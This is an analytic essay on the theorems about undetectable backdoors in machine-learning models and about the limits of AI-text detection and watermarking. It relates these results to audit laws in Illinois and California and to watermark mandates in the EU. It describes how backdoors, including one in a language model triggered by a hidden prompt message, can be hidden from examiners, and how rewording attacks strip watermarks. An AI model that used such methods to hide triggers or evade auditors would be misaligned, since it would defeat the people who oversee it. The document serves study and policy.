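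## Undetectable backdoors and the case against model audits

A reviewer who doubts a developer's safety case may want an outsider to examine the model. A dishonest developer could try to defeat the examiner with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control the model's output while everyone else sees normal behaviour. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that certain classes of examiners cannot find certain backdoors. Opponents of mandatory audits could cite these theorems to argue that audits are a waste of money if a dishonest developer can always pass.

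*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could plant a backdoor, then charge customers for instructions on changing a few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves them. The accuracy check will miss the backdoor because applications with exactly these changes almost never occur in ordinary data.

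### What examiners provably cannot find

Suppose somebody flips a coin and gives an examiner either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. An examiner who guesses which it is will be right half the time. The two kinds of model are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient examiner can do noticeably better than this. ("Efficient" means the same here as "tractable" in Agarwal's trilemma.)

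Like other cryptographic limits, this one holds for nearly every key, not only in the worst case. But it describes what happens as models and keys grow, so for a model of a particular size, someone still has to work out how long the best known detection method would take, as engineers do when they choose the length of an encryption key.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues first prove a theorem about examiners who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. A malicious trainer can turn any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, into a backdoored version, and no efficient examiner of this kind will find even one input on which the two versions differ. Someone who sees the backdoor used many times still can't produce a new altered input without the key. The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their existence,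 like the hardness of factoring, is widely believed but unproved.

This backdoor is visible to an examiner who can read the model's weights, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not disguise the added machinery, which works like software for checking digital signatures. An examiner who found it could not trigger it, but could fail the model for containing it.

The second theorem is about examiners who can see the model's architecture, weights and training data. It applies to only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random. The malicious trainer uses the agreed procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids) are hard to solve. Designers of encryption meant to resist quantum computers make the same assumption. For the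 other kind, the proof assumes that no efficient method can find a faint pattern planted in random data.

The paper's summary is broader than its theorems. It calls the findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability in the delegation of learning" and describes detecting backdoors in classifiers as impossible. The paper proves this for examiners who can only query the model. For examiners who have the weights, the proof covers only two kinds of network, which is why Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* mentions a focus on relatively simple models.

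The theorems also limit certification. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no small change to the input can fool, and a malicious trainer can produce classifiers that look the same but that a small change can always fool. An efficient certifier that sees only the finished model has to treat both kinds alike. If it never approves a vulnerable classifier, it will almost never approve a robust one either. This is worse than the first section's checker, which only sometimes answers "don't know".

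### Deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) extends the weights-visible result to neural networks with many layers. The paper assumes that even honest developers obfuscate their models before release, which means rewriting the code so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand it. They might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. If the obfuscation is strong enough, an examiner who has all the weights can't tell an honest obfuscated model from a backdoored one.

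The proof needs *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which makes any two programs of the same size and behaviour look alike. Cryptographers know how to do this in theory, but it is far too slow to use on real models. The theorem also doesn't cover an examiner who sees the model before the developer obfuscates it, so a regulator could require access to the original.

Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a version for language models, triggered by a secret message hidden in an innocent-looking prompt. The message hands control to a second, malicious model inside the first. This requires both obfuscation and a reliable way to hide messages in text. Unlike their backdoor for other networks, this version doesn't stop an observer who learns the secret from reusing it.

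A paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML removes the limit on the examiner's computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show how to backdoor a large class of feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training.
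- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

This backdoor does the reverse of the one in the loan example. The key holder makes an unusually large change to the input, and the output stays almost the same. A system that relied on such a network to detect altered images could miss the change.

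The statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks of this kind is not zero, but it shrinks as the first layer compresses the input more. If the distance were 2%, even an examiner with unlimited computing power would correctly guess which kind a network was at most 51% of the time.

Such an examiner could find the secret change by trying every possibility. But honestly trained networks of this kind also have inputs that can be changed in this way, although nobody can find the changes in a reasonable time. So finding one doesn't reveal whether the trainer planted it. A dishonest trainer differs from an honest one in knowing the secret, and the weights contain almost no evidence of that. An honest trainer could also use such a secret to prove who trained the model. The backdoor would stay hidden even if the cryptographic assumptions were false, but other people might then be able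 to make such changes too.

In a small demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network to give similar outputs for similar pictures of clothing, then used the backdoor to alter a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's output was much closer to the original's than the output for a different ankle boot was. In separate tests on a single layer, the best changes found by three search methods were hundreds of millions of times less effective than the planted one. The researchers leave for future work how close the honest and backdoored networks in the demonstration were, so the demonstration doesn't establish that an examiner would have missed the backdoor.

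They also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions. For the networks whose backdoor relies on lattice problems, anybody can efficiently fool the model more effectively than someone using the key. An examiner may be unable to detect the backdoor in such a model, but could discover by ordinary testing that the model is easy to fool.

| Result | Models covered | What the examiner has | Main assumption |
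|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, first theorem | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, second theorem | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard, or planted patterns are hard to find |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks that the developer obfuscates | Obfuscated weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
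| Bogdanov and colleagues | Feedforward networks that meet three conditions | Weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from matching it |

None of these theorems covers an ordinary, unobfuscated language model whose weights the examiner can read. Developers normally train a language model's first layer along with the rest, so the model doesn't meet Bogdanov and colleagues' first condition. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), an earlier method can plant a language-model backdoor that no efficient examiner can trigger, even with the weights, but it doesn't fully hide the backdoor's presence. Another preprint, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), extends backdoor hiding with visible weights to already-trained image classifiers, but not to language models.

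The evidence about language models is therefore mostly experimental. Kalavasis and colleagues list several experiments with planted triggers, including one by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which the triggers survived safety training. That result is good evidence that developers' safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but it doesn't prove that nobody could find one.

### From a hidden trigger to a useless audit

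The argument against audits is that a malicious trainer could hide a trigger that no audit can find. A clean audit would therefore prove nothing, and a law requiring audits would be useless.

The first step is true for some models and some auditors. For today's language models, it is a plausible guess if the auditor has the weights, and much better supported if the auditor can only send prompts. A legislator who accepts the step should therefore at least want auditors to be able to do more than send prompts. Even without a theorem, an auditor's failure to find a backdoor is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because attackers and defenders keep overtaking each other.

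The second step goes too far even if the first is true. Suppose that one developer in 100 plants a backdoor, and that the audit catches half of these backdoors and never flags a model without one. A clean audit then reduces the chance that a developer's model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.5%.

A defender of the argument could reply that dishonest developers would switch to methods that the audit can't catch. If they all did, a clean result would be no evidence about backdoors. However, the theorems currently protect a developer against an auditor who has the weights only if the developer uses an unusual kind of network or obfuscates the model heavily, and the auditor could treat either as suspicious.

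The last step assumes audits exist to find backdoors. Most faults in a model are there because nobody noticed them, and the theorems don't apply to these. In the loan example, an auditor could still find that the model wrongly rejects far more applicants from one district than from another. An auditor of an advanced language model might find that its developer skipped a risk assessment or protected the weights poorly.

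The theorems are also not evidence that any existing model has a backdoor. They show what a malicious trainer could do, and most developers have strong commercial reasons not to sabotage their own products. But where tampering with the random numbers is enough to plant a backdoor, one employee or intruder who controlled the generator could do it without anyone else at the company knowing.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues write that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor, and they call for research on defences that don't depend on finding it. They don't conclude that people should give up on accountability. A legislator could treat the risk as a reason to require more than an inspection of the finished model, and a government could treat it as a reason to avoid foreign suppliers, though the theorems apply equally to domestic suppliers it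 has no other reason to trust. The theorems don't settle which of these responses is best, or whether either is better than having no audits.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that people can't see and does no harm if there are none.

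The paper illustrates the idea with a program that does arithmetic and is wrong on a small share of inputs. Suppose it works with single digits and keeps only the last digit of each result. To add 3 and 4, a user picks a random digit, say 5, and asks the program for 3 + 5 and 4 − 5. The correct answers are 8 and 9 (because −1 becomes 9), and the program adds these to get 7. The user repeats this with other random digits and takes the most common result. If an attacker had corrupted the program's answer to 3 + 4, the user would usually still get 7, without learning that the program was wrong.

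The same idea works for a model that should predict a number, such as a price, with a linear formula. To get a reliable prediction for one customer, the defender queries the model at two random points that lie on a straight line with the customer's data, and calculates the customer's prediction from those two results. The attacker can't have corrupted many points without making the model noticeably inaccurate, so the predictions at both random points are probably accurate. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median of the calculated predictions. The method needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

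In the basic version, small errors in the model can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and the attacker can still choose where the prediction falls within the resulting margin of error. A more elaborate version reduces this growth and prevents the attacker from pushing the average prediction up or down, provided the noise in the real data isn't malicious.

The defender doesn't have to trust the trainer. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a random sample. The correct answers must also follow a sufficiently simple rule. The proofs cover rules that are close to linear or polynomial formulas, and a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows such a rule for good answers to medical questions or for secure computer code. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and leave open whether the method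 works for broader families of rules common in real data. Their theorems refute the claim that nobody can remove an undetectable backdoor, but don't provide a defence for language models.

They also discuss a 2024 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses both the data and the model, but the input to protect is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win in some cases but not in others.

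Simpler defences are less reliable. A user might train the model a little further to damage the backdoor, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. A user who noticed this would have good reason to be suspicious. A user might instead add random noise to each input and average the outputs. This works only if the noise is larger than the change the key holder makes, and too much noise makes the model useless. An attacker who targets one input can also corrupt the model's answers to everything near it.

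### Auditing the training run

The weights-visible theorems are about what an examiner can learn from a finished model and, in some cases, its training data. An auditor who can also check how the developer trained the model is in a much better position. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss ways for a trainer to prove that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, which the client can verify with little computation. Some of their backdoors require tampering only with random numbers, so the proof has to cover these numbers too. The client could supply them, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest.

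A simple check might catch a backdoor in the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study. Their malicious trainer tampers only with the random first layer, which never changes during training. The auditor could choose the seed, the starting number from which a standard program generates all the weights in that layer. After training, the auditor would run the program again and compare the result with the first layer of the finished model. A tampered layer would not match. This check could run on a laptop, and it could catch a backdoor that even an examiner with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect from the weights alone.

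The check is this easy only because the first layer stays fixed. In an ordinary language model, nearly all the weights change during training, so the auditor would have to verify or repeat the training. Proving that a training run was correct takes considerably more computation than the run alone, which would be a heavy burden for the largest models.

A more serious problem is that verified training suits clients who know which algorithm and data they want and are only renting computers. Developers of advanced AI choose their own methods and data. A proof that such a developer used the methods and data it chose doesn't show that they are harmless, because the developer could have put examples of the trigger into the training data. An auditor would have to examine the data as well. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that backdoors planted through the data are probably detectable, because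 existing statistical methods look for the traces they leave.

Auditors can also use evidence that is easier to obtain, such as training logs, records of who had access to the random number generator, and interviews with staff. A dishonest company could falsify all of this, but it would have to keep many records consistent and probably involve more people, any of whom might report the fraud. Records are more useful against a single dishonest employee, who may not be able to alter them.

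### What Illinois and California ask of auditors

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). California and New York already had laws on the safety practices of large developers. The Illinois law goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

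Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, written before the governor signed, describes the bill's audits as checks on whether a developer complies with its own AI safety framework. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover the assessment and reduction of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. Many of the bill's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

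Morrison Foerster calls these audits safety audits of AI models, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them compliance audits. The second description fits the summaries of the law better. A theorem about undetectable backdoors would be a strong objection to certifying that a model contains none, but it is hardly an objection to checking whether a company carried out the risk assessments it promised. If a developer promised in its framework to search for backdoors, an auditor could confirm that it had done the search, but not that the search would have found every backdoor.

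Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from transparency to verification, since earlier laws relied mostly on what developers wrote about themselves. An imperfect audit should therefore be compared with the developer's own account alone. A developer that skipped its promised tests could easily hide this in its own report, but less easily from an auditor who asked for the results.

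The Illinois approach has a weakness that doesn't depend on any theorem. If the auditor measures a developer against the developer's own framework, a company with modest promises can pass more easily than one with ambitious promises. But the approach would also let a developer add protections against backdoors. For instance, the developer could promise to take its random seeds from an outside party and to record every training run, and the auditor could check both.

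California's AB 1405, whose official title refers to the registration of AI auditors, became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, describes a process for auditors to enrol with a state agency and minimum standards for AI audits under state law. The bill changed after that analysis, so the final standards may differ.

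A registry can help the public identify auditors and hold them responsible for careless work, but it can't help even the best auditor find a backdoor that the evidence available to them doesn't reveal. Standards for audit reports could address part of this problem by requiring auditors to state whether they could only query the model, could also read its weights, or had access to the training run.

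## What the theorems on detecting AI-generated content prove

A teacher or an editor who wants to know whether an AI wrote a text usually has only the text itself, whereas an auditor can examine the model. Software can look for differences between human and AI writing, or it can check for a watermark, a hidden signal that the developer puts into everything its model writes. In 2023 researchers published a well-known negative theorem about each method. The theorems make different assumptions, so an opponent of labelling laws who cites one still has to make a separate case against the other method.

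### A limit on detecting unmarked text

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derive a limit on how well any detector can tell AI text from human text. The limit depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between two sources that produce texts at random, one human and one AI. TV is the largest difference, over all possible descriptions of a text, between the share of AI texts that fit the description and the share of human texts that do. For example, if 80% of AI texts and 30% of human texts have no spelling mistakes, TV is at least 0.5. It is 0 if both sources produce each text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

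Sadasivan and colleagues measure a detector by its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The theorem is:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV<sup>2</sup>/2

The proof starts from the definition of TV, which implies that the share of AI texts a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. So if TV is 0.5 and a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it catches at most 51% of AI texts. Averaging this maximum over all possible false alarm rates gives the formula. For a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

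| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts caught with 1% false alarms | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

The last column assumes that human and AI texts are equally common. The lowest possible error is then (1 − TV)/2. Schnell (2026) explains this standard formula for general readers in *Who Wrote This?*.

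Even an ideal detector may fall well short of the other limits. Suppose the evidence in each text amounts to a score, and the scores of human and AI texts follow bell curves of equal width. If the total variation distance between the curves is 0.5, the best detector has an AUROC of about 0.83. When it wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it catches only about 16% of AI texts.

The theorem is true of any two sources, and it does not establish how far apart human and AI writing are. Detection is hopeless only if that distance is close to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues themselves call the theorem "not a surprising result", but *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of detection methods, presents it as an impossibility result.

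### More texts and longer texts

A month later, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text to work with. For example, someone checking whether a bot runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. They accept the formula but apply it to collections of texts. They prove that if the distance between single texts is above zero, the distance between collections of independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

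Suppose the scores of human and AI posts again follow two equally wide bell curves, but the distance is only 0.1. The best detector is wrong about a single post 45% of the time. With 100 independent posts from the same account, the error falls to about 10%, and with 400 to about 0.6%. The number of posts needed can grow as fast as 1/TV<sup>2</sup>, so if the distance halves, a detector may need four times as many posts.

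As Schnell points out, the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the sources become more alike, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much a detector can gain from more evidence if some difference remains.

In its main form, the reply requires independent texts from a single source. An account doesn't meet this condition if its owner writes half the posts and has an AI write the rest. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) adds that a university may have only one essay, from a student whose usual writing it doesn't know.

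A longer essay also provides more evidence, but *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns against counting each token (a word or part of a word) as an independent text. According to Schnell, extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but it reduces the error to zero only under further assumptions. For instance, an essay that repeats its first paragraph ten times is longer but contains hardly any more evidence.

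Some newer results spell out assumptions under which length does help:

- *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives tests for whether a text came from one known model or from some source that differs from it enough. It proves that false alarms and missed AI texts both become exponentially rarer as texts get longer. For some pairs of models, no test can make both errors fall faster than exponentially.
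- *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) considers detectors that average a score over all tokens, and assumes that this average roughly follows a bell curve. If the difference between human and AI text is half as large per token, the detector needs four times as much text. Stricter limits on false alarms also require longer texts. If human and AI scores vary equally, a detector that catches 95% of AI texts needs about 1.8 times as much text to reduce false alarms from 1% to 0.01%.

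### How far apart the sources are now

The theorem doesn't show that detection will fail unless AI writing is becoming indistinguishable from human writing. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that it is, and calls detection a "transient phenomenon", on the grounds that developers train language models to match human text. This fairly describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text that people have written. But developers then train the model to be a helpful assistant, which can give it a style that few people share.

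Recent evidence suggests that the distance is still large, at least for text that nobody has edited. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 public collections. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. (One of the researchers works for the company that makes Pangram.)

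Under the 2023 theorem, the share of AI texts caught minus the share of human texts flagged can be at most TV, the distance between the two collections. These results therefore put that distance at about 0.97 or more.

Texts are harder to classify when a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the prose. The leading models detected the AI's involvement in only 77% to 81% of these texts, some of which were human drafts in which the AI had changed just 2% of the words. The theorems assume that each text comes from either a person or an AI, so they don't define the right answer for a text that comes from both. People can also try to evade detection by having another model reword AI text. When Sadasivan and colleagues did this repeatedly in 2023, the share caught by one of OpenAI's detectors fell from 100% to 60%.

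The distance also depends on whose writing the detector checks. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. In another study, researchers built detectors for a single standardised exam and reported near-perfect results, with no disadvantage for non-native speakers. A low error rate for one group of writers is therefore weak evidence about the error rate for another.

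Even an accurate error rate doesn't tell a teacher how likely it is that a flagged student used AI. Schnell gives the example of a detector that is right about 95% of human essays and 95% of AI essays. If AI wrote only 1% of all essays, it wrote only about 16% of the flagged ones. With the rates that Desai and colleagues found for Carbon, that figure would be about 99%. But Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram considered human, and with that many false alarms the figure would be about 66%. (An AI may in fact have written some of these articles.)

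### Weak and strong watermarks

A watermark is a pattern deliberately added to AI text. In one common design, the model uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before it writes each word, and slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can count the green words. If half of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 words has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of containing 130 or more green words.

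For someone who has the key, watermarked text is very different from human text, so the upper limit on AUROC is close to 1 and doesn't prevent reliable detection. The designers can also calculate the false alarm rate from the random choice of key, without knowing how people write. This is a considerable advantage over detectors that penalise non-native speakers.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak from strong watermarks by how well they survive attempts to remove them. A weak watermark survives only specified changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. At a minimum, the software must recognise copied and pasted text. A strong watermark survives any change an attacker with limited computing power can make without significantly lowering the quality of the text. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks are useful, for instance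 for keeping AI text out of training data or making cheating less convenient.

"Watermarks in the Sand" proves that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge how good a response is. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long enough series of these changes can lead from any good response to any other good response.

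The proof assumes that the detection software rarely flags human work. Nearly all good responses must then be unmarked, so a marked essay will almost always have unmarked alternatives that are just as good. If the attacker keeps changing the essay until the result no longer depends on the original, the result no longer depends on the key either, and the software will flag it no more often than any other unmarked text.

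The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which watermark the developer uses. In the simplest version of the theorem, if the software wrongly flags 10% of unmarked responses, the attacker succeeds about 45% of the time. This version guarantees success only if the original response was of at least median quality. If the second assumption also holds for worse responses, the success rate can approach 90%.

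The theorem is about preserving a text's quality, not its meaning. In a talk called *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Boaz Barak, one of its authors, uses the example of a student who just wants an A and would accept any essay that gets one. A different text of the same quality wouldn't be enough for someone who needed to preserve specific content, such as the details in a forged letter.

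Both assumptions can fail. For example, if a mathematical question has only one acceptable answer, the attacker can't replace it with another. But a developer can't watermark that answer either, because a watermark also needs several good responses to choose from. Time is a greater difficulty for the attacker. The number of changes needed depends on how quickly they erase the influence of the original, and the theorem gives no figure for real essays. The theorem would still be true if the attack took too long for a student to use.

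Zhang and colleagues tried their method on three text watermarks and two image watermarks. On average, it reduced the watermark signal to a level common in unmarked content. GPT-4 then compared the altered content with the originals on a scale from −1 to +1, where negative scores mean the original was better. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.14, a slight loss of quality. In the blog post *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) call the method a "proof of concept" and admit that it "does not work perfectly or very efficiently". They expect their assumptions to become more realistic, because better models will make it easier to judge and alter text without making it easier to embed a watermark.

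### Testing the assumptions

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, tested both assumptions. The researchers had Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, write 270 texts with three different watermarks. The prompts covered education, journalism and creative writing, and some left much more freedom than others. The researchers then altered the texts automatically in seven ways, from replacing single words to rewriting whole documents, with up to 1,000 changes per text.

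They tested whether the changes erased the influence of the original by giving a language model an altered text and two possible originals, and asking which one it came from. If the influence had disappeared, the model would have been right only half the time. Llama was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models correctly identified the original in the rest. So every altered text still had traces of its original after as many as 1,000 changes.

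This result means that the proof doesn't apply to these methods within these limits, but the watermarks may still have been removed. A story can lose most of its green words and keep its plot, which is enough to identify the original. The theorem assumes that the original's influence disappears because this guarantees success against every possible watermark, but removing a particular watermark may require much less change.

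Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can lead from any good response to any other. They ask how *Star Wars* could turn gradually into *The Lord of the Rings* if every version in between also had to be a good story. Good responses might form separate groups that small changes can't connect without passing through bad responses, in which case an attacker would have to accept some bad intermediate versions or make larger changes. They didn't test this experimentally.

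To test the assumption about quality, the researchers collected human judgements of 795 altered texts and compared them with those of automatic judges. The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for this task, had an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 combines the share of relevant cases a judge finds with the share of its claimed finds that are correct. The paper's summary loosely calls this figure accuracy. This judge was too expensive to use after every change, so the researchers ran the attacks with a cheaper one that scored 69.8%.

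The attacks removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average. Ten volunteers then compared some of the successful results with the originals and often found that the quality had fallen. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that the attacks both removed the watermark and preserved quality in 10.5% of cases.

This average covers 21 combinations of watermark and method, including several that never worked, but a real attacker would choose the most effective method. After the adjustment, the best method succeeded 49% of the time against one watermark, 23% against another and 18% against the third, although each figure is based on at most 20 reviewed texts. The success rate also depends on how strict the detector is. The researchers counted a watermark as removed if its score was low enough to pass a detector that wrongly flags about 2% of unmarked texts. A university that wanted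 far fewer false accusations would need a more lenient detector, which would miss more of the altered texts.

Other experiments have had much higher success rates at removing watermarks. Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly reworded passages of about 300 tokens that carried one of the watermarks Harel-Canada and colleagues later tested. The share of watermarked passages that the software recognised fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Of the reworded passages, 89% were rated highly for grammar or text quality.

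*Sandcastles in the Storm* therefore refutes the claim that the theorem describes what these particular attacks do in practice. This doesn't disprove the theorem, which applies only when its assumptions are true. Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that an unlimited number of changes might eventually erase all traces of the original, and that cheap reasoning models might judge quality well enough for an attack to succeed. The models they used as judges date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Their results also don't show that any of the three watermarks is strong, because the attacks removed each one from some texts without reducing quality.

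### What designers can prove about weak watermarks

Since 2023, cryptographers have proved several positive results about weak watermarks, which the impossibility theorem doesn't cover. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) specifies how close the altered text must stay to the original, and how long the copied passage must be, for its guarantee to hold. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) instead compares a watermark with an ideal rule for deciding which altered texts still count as the model's work, and proves that one family of watermarks is robust by that standard.

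Designers can also limit what counts as a successful attack. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) counts a removal only if the text keeps its content. Keeping the content is harder for the attacker than keeping only the quality, so a watermark could pass this test and still fail to stop Barak's student, who would be willing to submit a different essay of the same quality.

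The provable guarantees can be very narrow. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves that a watermark can survive any edits to a fixed share of a text, and that nobody without the key can detect it. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption and requires the model's word choices to be unpredictable enough. But the guaranteed share shrinks with roughly the seventh power of a parameter that depends on this unpredictability, so halving the parameter cuts the share to less than a hundredth of its size. The watermark might survive many more edits in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it survives when a student rewrites every other sentence.

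## The argument that watermark and detection mandates are pointless

The EU and California now require companies to put hidden marks in much of what their AI systems produce. Opponents call these rules futile because people can remove the marks. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on strong watermarking seems to support this argument, but neither law requires a mark that survives every attack.

### What the two laws require

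Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). Regulators can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

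California's SB 942 covers images, video and audio but not text. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, who must offer the public a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in their systems' output. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that SB 942 took effect in the same week as the EU rule.

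The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out practical steps for complying, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). About 190 organisations signed it, but only 82 signed the section on marking, according to a GeekWire column. Search Engine Journal reports that signatories don't have to watermark free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The Commission's guidelines also exclude source code and treat spellchecking, grammar correction and translation as editing that needs no mark. A company can therefore comply fully while leaving much of its output unmarked.

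Readers never see these marks. The AI Act separately requires open disclosure of AI-generated text, but Barnes & Thornburg explain that this requirement generally covers only published text that informs the public about certain topics. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

### Three opponents and their evidence

Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, advise governments against mandating unremovable labels, which they call "technically unfeasible for all harmful content". They cite no theorem in their notes. They cite only the product page of SynthID, Google's watermark, for the claim that no current technique can withstand advanced removal methods, and a University of Maryland news item headlined "Researchers Say Current AI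 Watermarks Are Trivial to Remove" for the claim that watermarks are not tamper-proof. Most of their other support for the technical claims comes from the Center's own posts. The report therefore relies at most on second-hand accounts of experiments, and experiments on the watermarks of 2023 can't establish what will always be unfeasible.

The report also describes SB 942 as requiring a hidden, "unremovable" label in every piece of AI-generated content. This leaves out the law's wording about feasibility and the fact that the law doesn't cover text. SB 942 doesn't impose a duty to do something unfeasible, though such a duty would be a serious flaw.

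The same two writers had quoted the EU's feasibility clause correctly five months earlier, in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*. But they concluded that the EU's AI Office should enforce watermarking only for media where the technology is "provably secure and robust". This standard is much stricter than the Act's. If the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues' theorem hold, text watermarking might never meet it, so a condition that sounds like a short delay could suspend the rule indefinitely.

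Lisinska and Castro recommend voluntary metadata instead of mandatory marks. The metadata is a signed record, stored in the file, of where the content came from and who changed it. They acknowledge that people can remove metadata too, so removability can't be their decisive objection to mandatory marks. Their better argument is that if someone removes the label from harmful content, people may believe it and come to harm, whereas removing a label from safe content does little damage.

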